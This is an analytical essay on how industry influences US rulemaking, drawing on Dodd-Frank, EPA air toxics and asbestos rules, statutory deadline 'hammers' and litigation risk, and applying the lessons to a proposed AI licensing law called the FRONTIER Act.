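A bank's shares should rise as soon as investors learn that a rule is better for the bank than they expected. Libgober and Carpenter used this idea to estimate what banks gained from commenting on the Federal Reserve's Dodd-Frank rules.

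The researchers first identified the minute when the Federal Reserve posted each announcement. They then measured how far a company's share price moved in the next hour, usually subtracting the whole market's movement, and ranked that move against the same hour on the previous 200 trading days. A rank of 50 means an unremarkable hour. Finally, they compared companies that had commented on the rule with financial companies that hadn't.

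Researchers have to measure the market's reaction to a proposed rule over minutes. At noon on 23 September 2016, the Federal Reserve proposed limits on banks' holdings of physical commodities such as oil and metals. Goldman, which was heavily involved in that business, lost more than $1 billion in market value within five minutes. Shares in MetLife, an insurer that the proposal didn't cover, traded normally. Goldman's value moved by about $1 billion on an average day, so a researcher using daily prices would have seen nothing unusual.

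When final rules came out, companies that had commented ranked between 5 and 12 points higher than those that had not. If commenting caused the difference, it was worth $3.2 billion to $7 billion in total. Foreign banks and companies outside finance gained nothing measurable from their comments. The 30 companies that commented on the Volcker Rule ranked 55 on average. Those whose letters the agencies cited in the section on market making did better than the other commenters, but with so few companies the gap could be due to chance.

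Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can misjudge a long rule within an hour of its release. Companies also choose whether to comment, and those that do may have been likely to gain anyway. A bank's shares should rise by the same amount whether an agency removes a useless test or a useful one that cost the bank just as much.

Libgober's 2020 article is a tougher test. He matched each company that commented with its most similar competitor that hadn't, using size, political spending and the number of lawyers in senior posts. The advantage from commenting disappeared in this comparison, as the two groups' shares moved almost identically when a final rule came out. Either the comments achieved nothing, or silent companies gained equally from the concessions, as Olson would predict. The $7 billion estimate therefore looks unreliable as a measure of what commenters gained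 for themselves.

The evidence that meetings influence rules is stronger. Companies that had met Federal Reserve officials before a proposal gained more when it appeared than similar companies that hadn't, by $1.5 billion to $5 billion in all. Libgober cautions that it's speculative to say the meetings caused these gains, but thinks early meetings work because they reach the middle-ranking staff who run a rulemaking while most choices are still open. Comments arrive later, and at the Federal Reserve junior lawyers often sorted them. Yackee's findings on early private contacts in transportation are consistent with this.

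He also read the first three requests in 215 comment letters from listed companies. About three-quarters of the letters received at least a partial concession, but only 5% had all three requests granted in full.

Dodd-Frank required the fees that banks collect from shops on each debit card purchase to be reasonable. The Federal Reserve's staff chose a fixed cap of 12 cents per purchase, and several of the board's governors questioned whether the board should set prices at all. The board received about 11,000 comments, and an attempt in the Senate to stop the rule narrowly failed. The final rule of June 2011 kept the staff's early decision to use a cap but raised it to 21 cents plus a small percentage of the purchase.

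Both figures, 12 cents and 21 cents, came from the staff's survey of 131 banks. The median cost of handling a purchase was 12 cents, so at that rate half the banks would have lost money on a typical purchase. The higher figure covered the costs of 80% of the banks. Either a shopkeeper who credited the 75% increase to lobbying or a banker who called it a correction would have a reasonable case. The statute can't settle the disagreement because it didn't specify whose costs should count.

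### Money and expertise

Large companies had an advantage over small ones as well as over the public. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) reports that while drafting the debit card rule, the Federal Reserve met individually with Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo but not with any small bank. Small banks were exempt from the rule's fee cap but feared that the capped fee would become the market price. Their association asked the Federal Reserve to require separate rates for exempt banks, but the Federal Reserve did not.

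Carpenter and colleagues collected all 264,709 comments on Dodd-Frank rules at seven agencies and matched 5,869 commenting organizations to records of their wealth. About 12% of commercial banks commented at least once, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. Within each type of organization, those that commented were richer. Non-profits that commented had average assets of $98 million, compared with $9 million for those that did not.

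The researchers then measured success much as Dwidar and Thomas did, by counting the words that each comment shared with the final document, but they counted only words in shared phrases of at least ten words. Comments from richer companies scored higher. Expertise seemed to explain most of that link, since richer companies used more technical terms and legal citations. Campaign donations and registered lobbying explained little of it. Comments from organizations with more members scored no higher.

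This measure has a serious weakness because it includes the preamble, where agencies discuss comments they reject as well as those they accept. Some of the "success" may therefore come from rejected comments. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that an agency and a commenter may have copied the same source. But when the researchers checked the highest-scoring comments by hand, they found real changes to the rules. In one case, Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests, persuaded the SEC to extend a restriction on banks' investments to those of their top employees. Critics of an industry can evidently influence rules too if they have the expertise.

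Influencing rulemaking is expensive. The New York Times reported in 2011 that one law firm charged about $100,000 for a 17-page letter on the definition of a bank-owned hedge fund. Most of this spending never appears in lobbying records. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that 6,155 people met the Federal Reserve's board about Dodd-Frank between 2010 and 2018, and only 953 of them were registered lobbyists. *Unreported regulatory lobbying could be worth up to nearly half a billion* (Rojas Egoavil, Libgober and Carpenter, 2024) estimates that five large banking groups may spend up to $458 million a year on influencing regulators, more than 20 times what they report as lobbying. That figure is an upper estimate, but even a quarter of it would far exceed the budget of any group opposing them.

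*Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reviews the wider evidence on banks and concludes that it is consistent with regulatory capture. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because few of the studies could meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

### Pay clawbacks and small-business loans

Some Dodd-Frank rules were delayed more than they were changed. Section 954 requires listed companies to recover, or "claw back", bonuses that executives earned based on accounts that later proved wrong, even if the executives did nothing dishonest. Congress set no deadline for the rule. The SEC proposed it in 2015 and adopted it in October 2022, more than twelve years after the Act passed.

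The final version was stricter than the proposal and also covers errors too small to make a company reissue its old accounts. If dilution were the only measure, this would count as a defeat for industry. But the rule applies only to pay that executives received from October 2023 onwards, so it will never cover bonuses from the previous thirteen years.

Section 1071 has a worse record. It requires lenders to report data on loan applications from small businesses, including those owned by women and minorities, so that regulators can detect discrimination. In 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created, told lenders that they did not have to comply until it had written a rule. It proposed one in 2021, after campaigners sued over the delay, and issued the final rule in March 2023. The final rule covered lenders that make at least 100 small-business loans a year, up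 from 25 in the proposal.

Lenders challenged the rule in court, and the bureau postponed the starting date several times. In November 2025, under new leadership, it proposed to raise the threshold to 1,000 loans a year and to delay the start of collection to January 2028. Under the timetable then in force, the largest lenders would have started in July 2026 and sent their first reports in 2027, seventeen years after Congress ordered the data collection.

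The bureau's 2025 proposal also dropped several kinds of information that the bureau itself had added to the rule, such as interest rates and the reasons for refusing a loan. It kept the items that Congress had listed in the statute. The list in H.R. 8094 might protect the bill's disclosure rules in the same way, though not its coverage thresholds.

### Rules that held, and changes that fixed mistakes

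Other parts of Dodd-Frank took effect fairly promptly and largely intact. In 2013 the CFTC began requiring companies to put common interest-rate swaps through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties so that the failure of one is less likely to ruin the other. Most such swaps are now cleared. Banks lobbied over the details, but Congress had specifically required clearing, and the world's largest economies had agreed to it in 2009.

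The mortgage rules also came on time. Congress required lenders to check that borrowers could repay, and this duty would take effect automatically in January 2013 if the bureau had not issued a rule by then. The bureau issued its rule that month. Lenders wanted a rule because it defined a class of safer mortgages that gave them protection from lawsuits, while the statute alone would have left them unsure how to comply. The Volcker Rule's fallback did not give banks the same reason to want a rule, because they expected a long transition whether or not the agencies finished.

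Some of the changes that banks won also seem to have corrected mistakes in the statute. Congress had defined the restricted funds as those relying on two exemptions in a 1940 investment law. Krawiec notes that ordinary parent companies and their subsidiaries can rely on the same exemptions, so a literal reading could have stopped a bank from owning parts of its own business. Hardly anyone thinks Congress intended that, and the 2013 exclusion for wholly owned subsidiaries fixed it. The definition was also too lax, because it missed some commodity funds that carried similar risks. The final rule covered many of those, so in this case the agencies fixed more than the mistakes that hurt banks.

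SIFMA's warning about trading had some basis too. Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Alex Zhou found in 2018 that newly downgraded corporate bonds became harder to trade after the Volcker Rule, as the banks it covered did less market making. This happened under the softened rule, and Appendix B might have made it worse. The finding doesn't show whether the rule did more good than harm, since a study of bond trading can't measure the value of preventing a bank failure.

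Capital requirements, which make banks fund themselves partly with shareholders' money so that they can absorb losses, resisted weakening for longer than most Dodd-Frank rules. In 2015 the Federal Reserve adopted an extra requirement for the eight largest American banks that was generally higher than the international standard. Wells Fargo had asked it to give a bank's size less weight in the formula, but the final rule kept that weight unchanged. In 2026, however, the Federal Reserve proposed to reduce the capital that large banks must hold. The banks asked for further changes in June (Reuters, *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, 2026), and the board scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

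## Environmental statutes before and after Congress added detail

Environmental law offers a rough test of whether the banks would have won less if Dodd-Frank had defined its terms more tightly. In the 1970s Congress gave EPA broad mandates to deal with toxic air pollution and dangerous chemicals. Neither mandate produced much, and Congress later rewrote both in more detail, the air law in 1990 and the chemicals law in 2016.

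### Toxic air pollutants

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and set emission limits that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". By 1990 EPA had regulated only seven pollutants, according to GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006).

The mandate failed partly because it was so demanding. Scientists can't identify a safe dose of many carcinogens, so a literal reading could have required zero emissions and closed whole industries. Once EPA listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose limits, but officials could avoid the problem by leaving the pollutant off the list. Companies opposed many of the limits, but an agency that thinks a standard is unworkable may do little even without pressure from industry.

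The 1990 amendments took most of these decisions away from EPA. Congress listed 190 substances and based the initial limits on what the cleanest plants were already achieving. EPA had to group large industrial sites into categories, such as cement works or semiconductor factories. In each category, the limits for existing plants had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12%, or by the cleanest five if the category had fewer than thirty plants.

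Suppose a category contains 100 plants, and the cleanest 12 release an average of 2 grams of benzene per ton of product. EPA may set a limit of 2 grams or less but not 5, even if the owners of the other 88 plants object to the cost. EPA doesn't have to estimate how many cancers the limit will prevent, but it does need emissions data from the industry, and companies can still argue about which plants belong in the same category.

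GAO reported in 1991 that EPA officials thought the new timetable was ambitious but achievable, although more than 55 rules were due within two years. The agency issued 96 standards covering 158 industry categories between 1993 and 2004. A senior official told GAO that EPA had never issued so many standards for one program in so short a time. The table shows the position in April 2006.

| Task | Required | Done on time | Done late | Overdue | Not yet due |
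|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits for large industrial sites | 158 | 4 | 154 | 0 | 0 |
| Later reviews of those limits | 192 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 150 |
| Limits for small sites, such as dry cleaners | 70 | 0 | 16 | 54 | 0 |
| Study and rule on vehicles and fuels | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

EPA's output therefore rose far more than its punctuality. It was more than two years late for 63 of the 158 industrial categories.

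The unfinished tasks were important too. Large industrial sites released only 20% of toxic emissions by weight in 2002, while small sites released 30% and vehicles and other mobile sources 41%. EPA officials said they had dealt with the greatest risks. They may have, since some pollutants are much more dangerous than others, but GAO found that the agency had no reliable data on how much its rules had reduced risk.

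In the later reviews, EPA has to consider health again by asking whether the most exposed people still face an extra cancer risk above one in a million. In November 2021, 93 of these reviews were overdue, almost half of them by more than five years, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy* (2022). The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* reports that EPA missed 84% of more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines, by 4.3 years on average.

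The deadlines did give people outside the agency something simple to enforce. Wagner and colleagues found that EPA issued 66 of the 90 standards in their study under court orders. Environmental groups probably brought the lawsuits that led to those orders. Such cases cost little to litigate because the only questions are whether Congress set a date and whether EPA missed it.

Environmental groups could also enforce the minimum based on the cleanest plants. Courts had ruled on six of the standards, and environmental groups had won five of those cases. EPA had repeatedly declined to limit a pollutant because most plants in the industry had no way of controlling it, although the statute required a limit. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the standard for brick kilns partly for this reason. EPA did not replace it until 2015, so even a victory for stricter regulation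 brought a long delay. Judges would have had more trouble catching these omissions under a phrase like "ample margin of safety" or the FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels".

### Industry's influence on the ninety standards

Wagner and colleagues studied nearly all the standards that EPA issued for large industrial sites between 1994 and 2009. They used EPA's logs to count the agency's contacts with outside groups, including those before it proposed a standard.

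| Group | Contacts per rule before the proposal | Share of comments | Share of rules it commented on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 170 | 81% | 100% |
| State regulators | 9 | about 8% | 80% |
| Public interest groups | 0.7 | 4% | 48% |

About half of industry's contacts arose from EPA's formal requests for information, and EPA also started more than a third of the informal correspondence, so these contacts were not all lobbying. One official said that without industry's help the agency would write "rules that are ridiculous". But a corporate official described sending EPA a 300-page draft regulation and explanation before the agency had really begun its own work, and thought the submission had a tremendous impact.

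Law students coded EPA's published responses to the comments it considered significant to see what happened after the proposal. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA made changes in response to 13. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. Fewer than a fifth of the changes concerned only paperwork or compliance dates. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

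The 83% figure largely reflects who was asking for changes. The difference in rejection rates is more informative, although an agency may prefer deleting a requirement to adding one, because an addition can force it to propose the rule again. The coders also often disagreed about which changes strengthened a rule, and they could not separate large changes from small ones or corrections from concessions. The court cases are better evidence that some standards were too weak, because judges compared those standards with a minimum Congress had set. But there were only six cases, and the groups that sued had presumably picked rules they expected to overturn.

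EPA revised 63 of the 90 standards after finishing them, an average of five times each, and most of the revisions were made without public comment. About 13% of the revisions had titles such as "stay" or "exemption", which suggests that they helped industry. Others may have been technical corrections, since at least half of the revised rules showed no sign of a petition or lawsuit. Formal challenges were more evenly split between industry and public interest groups than comments were. Industry alone challenged nine rules, public interest groups alone challenged four, and both challenged another seven.

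Industry thus kept a great deal of influence after Congress specified the pollutants, the method and the dates. A company could no longer ask EPA to decide that benzene was harmless, but it could ask for a separate category, an exemption or less monitoring. No comparable study exists of the few rules EPA issued before 1990, so we cannot tell whether the added detail reduced industry's influence or only moved it to smaller questions.

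The rules received little attention outside the industries. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90, and public interest groups filed about ten comments on each of those, compared with 1.4 on each of the others. Olson's theory would predict this, but most of the articles appeared after the comment period, so the groups' campaigning may have attracted the press. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the deadline suits made matters worse by leaving EPA more dependent on companies for data.

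### Asbestos and "unreasonable risk"

The wording of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is closer to that of the FRONTIER Act. EPA could restrict a chemical already on the market only if it posed an "unreasonable risk". Congress didn't define the phrase, but it told EPA to consider health effects and the economic consequences of a restriction. Tens of thousands of chemicals already on sale in 1976 needed no safety testing, as Rothschild notes in *Unreasonable Risk* (2023).

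Congress was more specific about the limits on EPA's authority, and this detail restrained the agency instead of the companies. EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately.

EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the dangers were well known. It announced its plans in 1979 and in 1989 issued a rule to ban most asbestos products in three stages. EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of calculation, and cost between $450 million and $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion.

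The court objected mainly that EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action. To show that a ban was the least burdensome adequate option, the agency should have started with the mildest measures, such as warning labels, and worked upwards, estimating the costs and benefits of each. EPA had considered five kinds of ban, but they differed only in their dates.

The court also examined the cost of banning individual products. EPA's totals imply that the whole ban would cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved. But banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million each. EPA replied that the pipe ban would save more lives after 2000, when its calculation stopped. Smith objected that the agency had chosen this short period itself and could not use the uncounted lives to justify almost any cost.

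Some of this criticism was fair, since a thirteen-year calculation makes little sense for diseases that can take decades to appear. EPA had also ignored the cancer risk of likely substitutes, and it disclosed an important method of estimating exposure only after the public hearings were over. But having to work out the costs and benefits of every milder option was a heavy burden for a substance with so many uses. EPA never reissued the rule, and it did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section before Congress amended the law.

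After studying EPA's archives, Rothschild argues that the agency could have justified its asbestos ban with information it already had, but refused to count all the benefits or put a money value on them. EPA had also spent years arguing with the Office of Management and Budget, OIRA's parent office, over whether workplace regulators should deal with asbestos instead. Rothschild thinks the agency's choices and this dispute did more damage than the wording of the Act, whereas many environmentalists and EPA staff concluded that the duty to balance costs and benefits had made the Act useless. Better figures would have helped EPA, though the court might still have demanded an estimate for each milder alternative.

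A company challenging an AI licensing rule could reuse some of the manufacturers' arguments, because the FRONTIER Act also involves comparing benefits with risks. The company could ask how many catastrophes a stricter assessment would prevent, and nobody has a reliable estimate. But the bill has no "least burdensome" clause, so the Under Secretary would not have to rule out every milder option first.

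### The bargain of 2016

By the 2010s, states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards. Manufacturers often reformulated a product nationwide to satisfy the strictest state, and the chemical industry pressed Republicans in Congress for uniform federal rules. According to Rothschild, Democrats accepted broader preemption of state law in return for a requirement that EPA ignore costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. EPA still had to consider costs when choosing restrictions, but Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and set deadlines for evaluating and regulating chemicals.

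Congress used preemption more carefully here than the FRONTIER Act's sponsors propose to. States generally can't impose new restrictions on a chemical while EPA is evaluating its risks, but this pause ends if EPA misses its deadline, so a company that dislikes state regulation has a reason to want the evaluation finished on time. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would stay blocked no matter how late the agency was.

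EPA tried again with asbestos and in March 2024 banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type that companies still imported. Its 2022 proposal would have given chlorine manufacturers two years to stop using chrysotile. The final rule gave them at least five years, and up to twelve for some plants. That was a large concession on timing, but it may also reflect how long it takes to rebuild a chlorine plant.

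In June 2025, under a new administration, EPA told the Fifth Circuit that it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped the idea a month later. On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge to the rule. Chemical trade associations had argued that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups wanted stronger protection. Judge Engelhardt wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that none of them had shown standing, the legal right to bring the case. According to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), the ban is the first on asbestos under the Act to survive an appeal. But the judges never considered whether EPA had justified it, so its survival is little evidence of whether the 2016 wording is easier to defend.

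The same court had already struck down another 2024 rule, in which EPA banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, and allowed the others under strict controls. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the judges ruled unanimously in September 2026, rejecting the legal reasoning and evidence behind the rule. They also threw out EPA's finding that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026).

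The 2016 amendments have therefore produced more regulation than the old law did, but courts have not reliably upheld it. Congress left "unreasonable risk" undefined, and EPA still has to prove it for each chemical. Rothschild had warned that removing costs from the risk decision would not help an agency that failed to measure the harm properly.

### Statutory hammers

An agency's missed deadline matters more when companies also suffer from it. Congress applied this idea in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, passed a year after EPA's head, Anne Gorsuch, resigned during a dispute over toxic waste site cleanup. The amendments included several "hammers", fallback provisions that would take effect automatically if EPA missed a deadline.

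The best known of these provisions concerned landfills. EPA had to set treatment standards for five groups of hazardous waste, and companies could then bury the waste only if they had treated it. If EPA missed certain deadlines, companies could not bury the waste at all.

| Waste | Deadline | If EPA set no standard | When EPA acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Complete landfill ban | 7 November 1986 |
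| Wastes that California already restricted | 8 July 1987 | Complete landfill ban | 8 July 1987 |
| First third of other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Landfill allowed on conditions | On the deadline, for some wastes |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Landfill allowed on conditions | On the deadline, for some wastes |
| Final third, and any left over | 8 May 1990 | Complete landfill ban | On the deadline |

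EPA met every date, despite its poor record elsewhere. For the wastes in the middle rows, a company could keep using a modern landfill if it certified that no practical treatment was available, an arrangement lawyers called the "soft hammer". EPA left many of those wastes without a standard until 1990, when the complete ban would have applied to them. The agency and the statute were the same throughout, so the severity of the fallback probably explains the difference.

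A complete ban would have left many manufacturers with nowhere to put their waste, so they needed EPA to finish its rules on time. Mortgage lenders were in a similar position under Dodd-Frank. But a rule issued on time can still be weak. EPA could postpone a ban for up to two years where the country lacked treatment capacity, and the agency often did. In 1992 a court struck down part of the last rule because it let companies dilute some wastes without treating the toxic chemicals in them.

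Congress put a milder hammer provision in the 1990 air toxics law. If EPA was 18 months late with a standard, each plant had to apply for its own emission limit. The permitting authority, usually a state, would set that limit at the level it thought EPA would have chosen. In 2002, with many standards overdue, EPA gave plants up to two more years to complete their applications. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued over the extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics*. Companies have little reason to fear a fallback if the agency that missed the deadline can postpone it.

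An AI law could use the same device by forbidding very large developers to release new models after a fixed date unless a licensed verifier had assessed them. Developers would then want the agency to issue a licensing rule quickly, but they might also want a lenient one. If the agency still failed to issue the rule in time, the public would lose access to useful new models. Congress could instead name an existing testing standard to apply until the agency wrote a better one, but an undemanding default would give developers no reason to press for the new rule.

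### Other explanations, and the risk of bad detail

Other things changed in these programs besides the level of detail. In 1990 Congress introduced the list of pollutants, the technology standard, the deadlines and the hammer provision together, so researchers can't separate their effects. Congress also chose to rewrite laws that had failed badly, and some improvement might have followed almost any reform.

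A smaller share of funding may also explain part of the backlog. GAO reported that air toxics received 18% to 19% of EPA's clean air funding between 2000 and 2003 but only 12% in 2005. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has also given agencies less room to interpret the statutes they administer.

Presidents have less predictable effects. Wagner and colleagues found that EPA was, if anything, more inclined to weaken air toxics rules in response to industry comments under Bill Clinton than under George W. Bush. In other cases a new administration changed the outcome. EPA set national rules for coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations, in 2015. Utilities petitioned for changes after the 2016 election, and by July 2018 EPA had relaxed the rules, saving the industry an estimated $28 million to $31 million a year, according to Walters's *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (2019). Listing a pollutant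 in a statute does not permanently fix the level of protection either. In the first half of 2026 EPA rolled back limits on ethylene oxide, one of the pollutants Congress listed in 1990, according to Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026).

Detailed statutes can also lock in poor standards. The limits based on the cleanest plants don't explicitly account for how poisonous a substance is, so until the later review a mild pollutant may get as much attention as a deadly one. Congress told EPA to keep the list of pollutants up to date, but GAO found that by 2006 the agency had not reviewed the list, despite evidence that harmful chemicals were missing. EPA did not add its first new pollutant, the solvent 1-bromopropane, until January 2022. A trade group for makers of competing solvents had asked for the addition in 2010, the kind of request Stigler would have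 expected.

A list of dangerous AI capabilities could go out of date much faster than a list of chemicals. The formula for small industries, which sets the legal minimum at the average of the five best performers, would also work badly for frontier AI. The five best developers might be almost the whole industry, and their average would become the minimum however unsafe it was.

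## Lawsuits and the threat of lawsuits

A company that fails to change a rule during rulemaking can still challenge it in court, as manufacturers did with EPA's 1989 asbestos ban. The threat of a lawsuit also affects rules that never reach court, because officials write them with a possible challenge in mind.

Companies usually rely on one or more of four arguments. The examples in the table imagine a licensing rule under the FRONTIER Act.

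| Ground | The company's argument | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of authority | Congress never gave the agency this power | The rule orders developers to pause training, but the statute mentions only assessments |
| Poor reasoning | The agency ignored evidence, alternatives or serious comments | The rule requires a test, and the agency never answered evidence that the test is unreliable |
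| Procedural fault | The agency skipped or rushed a required step | The final rule contains a duty that nobody could have foreseen from the proposal |
| Constitutional claim | The rule or the statute violates the Constitution | The rule makes a developer publish a statement about risk that it disputes |

What an agency can do after losing a lawsuit depends on why it lost. If it skipped a required step, it can go back and complete it. If it reasoned badly, it can write a better explanation, though that may take years. If it lacked authority, it needs a new statute from Congress, but even a new statute may not save a requirement that violates the Constitution.

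### How often companies sue and win

For decades, lawyers and officials repeated a claim by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA, that opponents challenged 80% of the agency's rules in court. *Litigating EPA Rules* (Coglianese and Walters, 2020) describes the figure as a back-of-the-envelope hunch.

Litigants challenged about 26% of EPA's rules in court, and 35% of its most significant ones. *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (Coglianese 2002) combined these figures with other studies to estimate how often a lawsuit blocks a rule. Of 1,000 EPA rules, about 260 would face a challenge. Only 75 challenges would reach an appeals court decision, and EPA would win at least half of those outright. Courts would send back at most 38 rules, and the ruling would seriously obstruct EPA's plans for about five of them, or 0.5% of the 1,000.

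Coglianese warns that the studies used different samples, so the estimate is rough. The estimate also leaves out what companies gain from settlements, which often end these cases. An agency can settle by promising to revise the rule, which gives the company a concession without a court ruling against the agency.

The odds are much worse for important rules. Johnson found in *Ossification's demise* that opponents challenged 75% of the economically significant rules that EPA finished between 2001 and 2005, although these made up less than 1% of its output. He also reports that in most studies courts invalidated 30% to 40% of challenged rules. According to the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, EPA won only 23 of the 69 cases involving the agency that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided during the Clinton administration.

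*Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) followed 126 economically significant regulations that 38 agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later finalized. Courts overturned at least part of 23 of them, or 18%. This is probably the best guide to the prospects of an AI licensing rule, though the sample leaves out rules that agencies abandoned, some perhaps for fear of losing in court.

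A low rate of defeat in court is also hard to interpret. Coglianese and Walters found that EPA faced a fairly modest rate of court review and invalidation in its first fifty years, and they credit professional staff who learned to manage the legal risk. Those staff may have written better-supported rules, or they may have dropped the provisions most likely to lose. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that the federal car safety regulator dropped such provisions after defeats in the early 1970s, when it turned from new standards to recalls. Coglianese replied that the regulator's safety regulations had grown from 218 pages in 1976 to 484 in 1996. But a longer rulebook can still lack the standards manufacturers would have fought hardest.

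Agencies have also tried to prevent lawsuits by negotiating a rule with companies and campaigners before proposing it. Opponents still challenged six of EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for its significant rules in general. Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation makes lawsuits more likely, but it evidently doesn't always prevent them.

Companies aren't the only ones who sue agencies. In one review of major cases about agencies' economic analysis, cited by Carrigan and colleagues, 56% of the rulings against an agency suggested that it had regulated too little. But many lenient rules never reach a judge. Wagner saw signs that many of EPA's air toxics standards served the public poorly, though few ended up in court.

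### Two defeats for financial regulators

Shareholders who want to replace a company's directors normally have to pay for their own campaign materials. Dodd-Frank expressly allowed the SEC to let them put candidates on the company's ballot. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that gave this right to shareholders who had held at least 3% of a company for three years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued.

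In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because it found the SEC's economic analysis inadequate. According to Posner (2011), one of the SEC's mistakes was to rely on a study in which 15% of companies would face a contested election when it argued that the rule would help shareholders, but use a lower estimate when it calculated the costs. The court also held that the SEC had failed to support its predictions or respond to substantial problems that commenters raised, according to Justia's *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC* (2011).

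Some of this criticism was deserved, because an agency shouldn't use one forecast for benefits and another for costs. But *The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable* (Guynn, 2013) argues that the court's scrutiny appeared to go well beyond the usual standard and gave the SEC little or no deference. The SEC never reissued the rule. Shareholders had to seek the same right one company at a time, and most of the largest companies eventually granted it.

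The SEC was unusually exposed to lawsuits because its statutes require it to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation. It had also chosen to weigh costs and benefits long before Congress required it to consider those factors. *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis* compares that choice, in retrospect, to a "suicide mission". In 2012 SEC staff issued guidance that brought economists into rulemaking from the start. This probably improved the rules, but it also added work at an agency that was already missing deadlines.

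The findings of Carrigan and colleagues suggest that good economic analysis helps an agency defend a rule in court only in some cases. Trained evaluators scored the analysis behind each of 126 rules from 0 to 20. A better analysis went with a lower risk of defeat, but only among the 53 rules for which the agency had explained how it used the analysis. If the agency explained how it used a poor analysis, the risk rose. An agency with a weak analysis is therefore safer not explaining how it used it, which is a bad incentive. An AI agency could easily be in that position, because nobody has good data on the probability of a catastrophe.

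The CFTC lost a different kind of case over position limits, which cap how many contracts one speculator can hold in a commodity such as oil or wheat. Dodd-Frank directed the agency to set these limits, and in 2011 it adopted them for 28 kinds of contract. Two trade associations, including SIFMA, sued, and a federal judge struck the limits down in September 2012, two weeks before they were due to take effect.

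The CFTC had argued that Congress required the limits, so it didn't need to find them necessary. The judge thought the statute was ambiguous, because Dodd-Frank had kept an older clause about limits that the agency "finds are necessary". He told the CFTC to use its expertise to decide what the statute meant. The agency made new proposals in 2013, 2016 and 2020 before adopting a final rule in October 2020. Most traders had to comply from January 2022, more than nine years after the original date. Older limits on nine farm products stayed in force in the meantime.

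The CFTC lost years because it claimed the law left it no choice. An Under Secretary could make the same mistake by calling a strict safety test mandatory when the FRONTIER Act's wording allowed several tests.

Some rules from this period survived court challenges. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit upheld a CFTC registration rule for some investment funds, ruling that the agency didn't have to quantify benefits that nobody could measure.

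### When a weaker rule is the better bet

Officials who care only about the public can still weaken a rule because they fear a lawsuit. Suppose the Under Secretary must choose between two licensing rules, and a rule that a court strikes down does the public no good.

| Rule | Value if it survives | Chance of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Milder | 70 | 85% | 59.5 |

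The milder rule is the better choice on these figures unless the strict rule has at least a 59.5% chance of surviving in court. A researcher comparing both drafts would record a large dilution, even though nobody had captured the agency.

Companies may still have caused the change. Suppose the strict rule had a 65% chance of surviving a lawsuit from an ordinary opponent, but the developers' expensive lawyers reduced it to 50%. The strict rule's expected value would fall from 65 to 50, below that of the milder rule, and the agency would switch. The developers would have won without suing or persuading anyone that the strict rule was wrong. Acs and Coglianese suspected this kind of intimidation when they found that agencies proposed fewer rules after heavier lobbying.

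The comparison changes if the agency can try again. Suppose it issues the strict rule, loses in court, and then issues the milder one. If the delay destroyed half the milder rule's value, the strict rule would add 50 and the second attempt about 15, for a total of 65, so starting with the strict rule would be better. But if a replacement takes as long as the position limits did, or never comes, starting with the milder rule may well be the better choice.

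The agency might also write the rule so that its parts can stand alone. Suppose a court would uphold the whole strict rule 50% of the time, strike only its additional requirements 35% of the time, and strike everything 15% of the time. The expected value would be 50 plus 24.5, or 74.5, which is higher than that of either original option. Agencies often include a clause asking courts to preserve whatever is lawful, but a judge may decide that the parts don't make sense separately.

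Officials have to guess these probabilities, and they may be too pessimistic. A lawyer who advises caution is rarely blamed for benefits the public never received. A milder rule may also be safer because people who think it too lenient often lack standing to challenge it.

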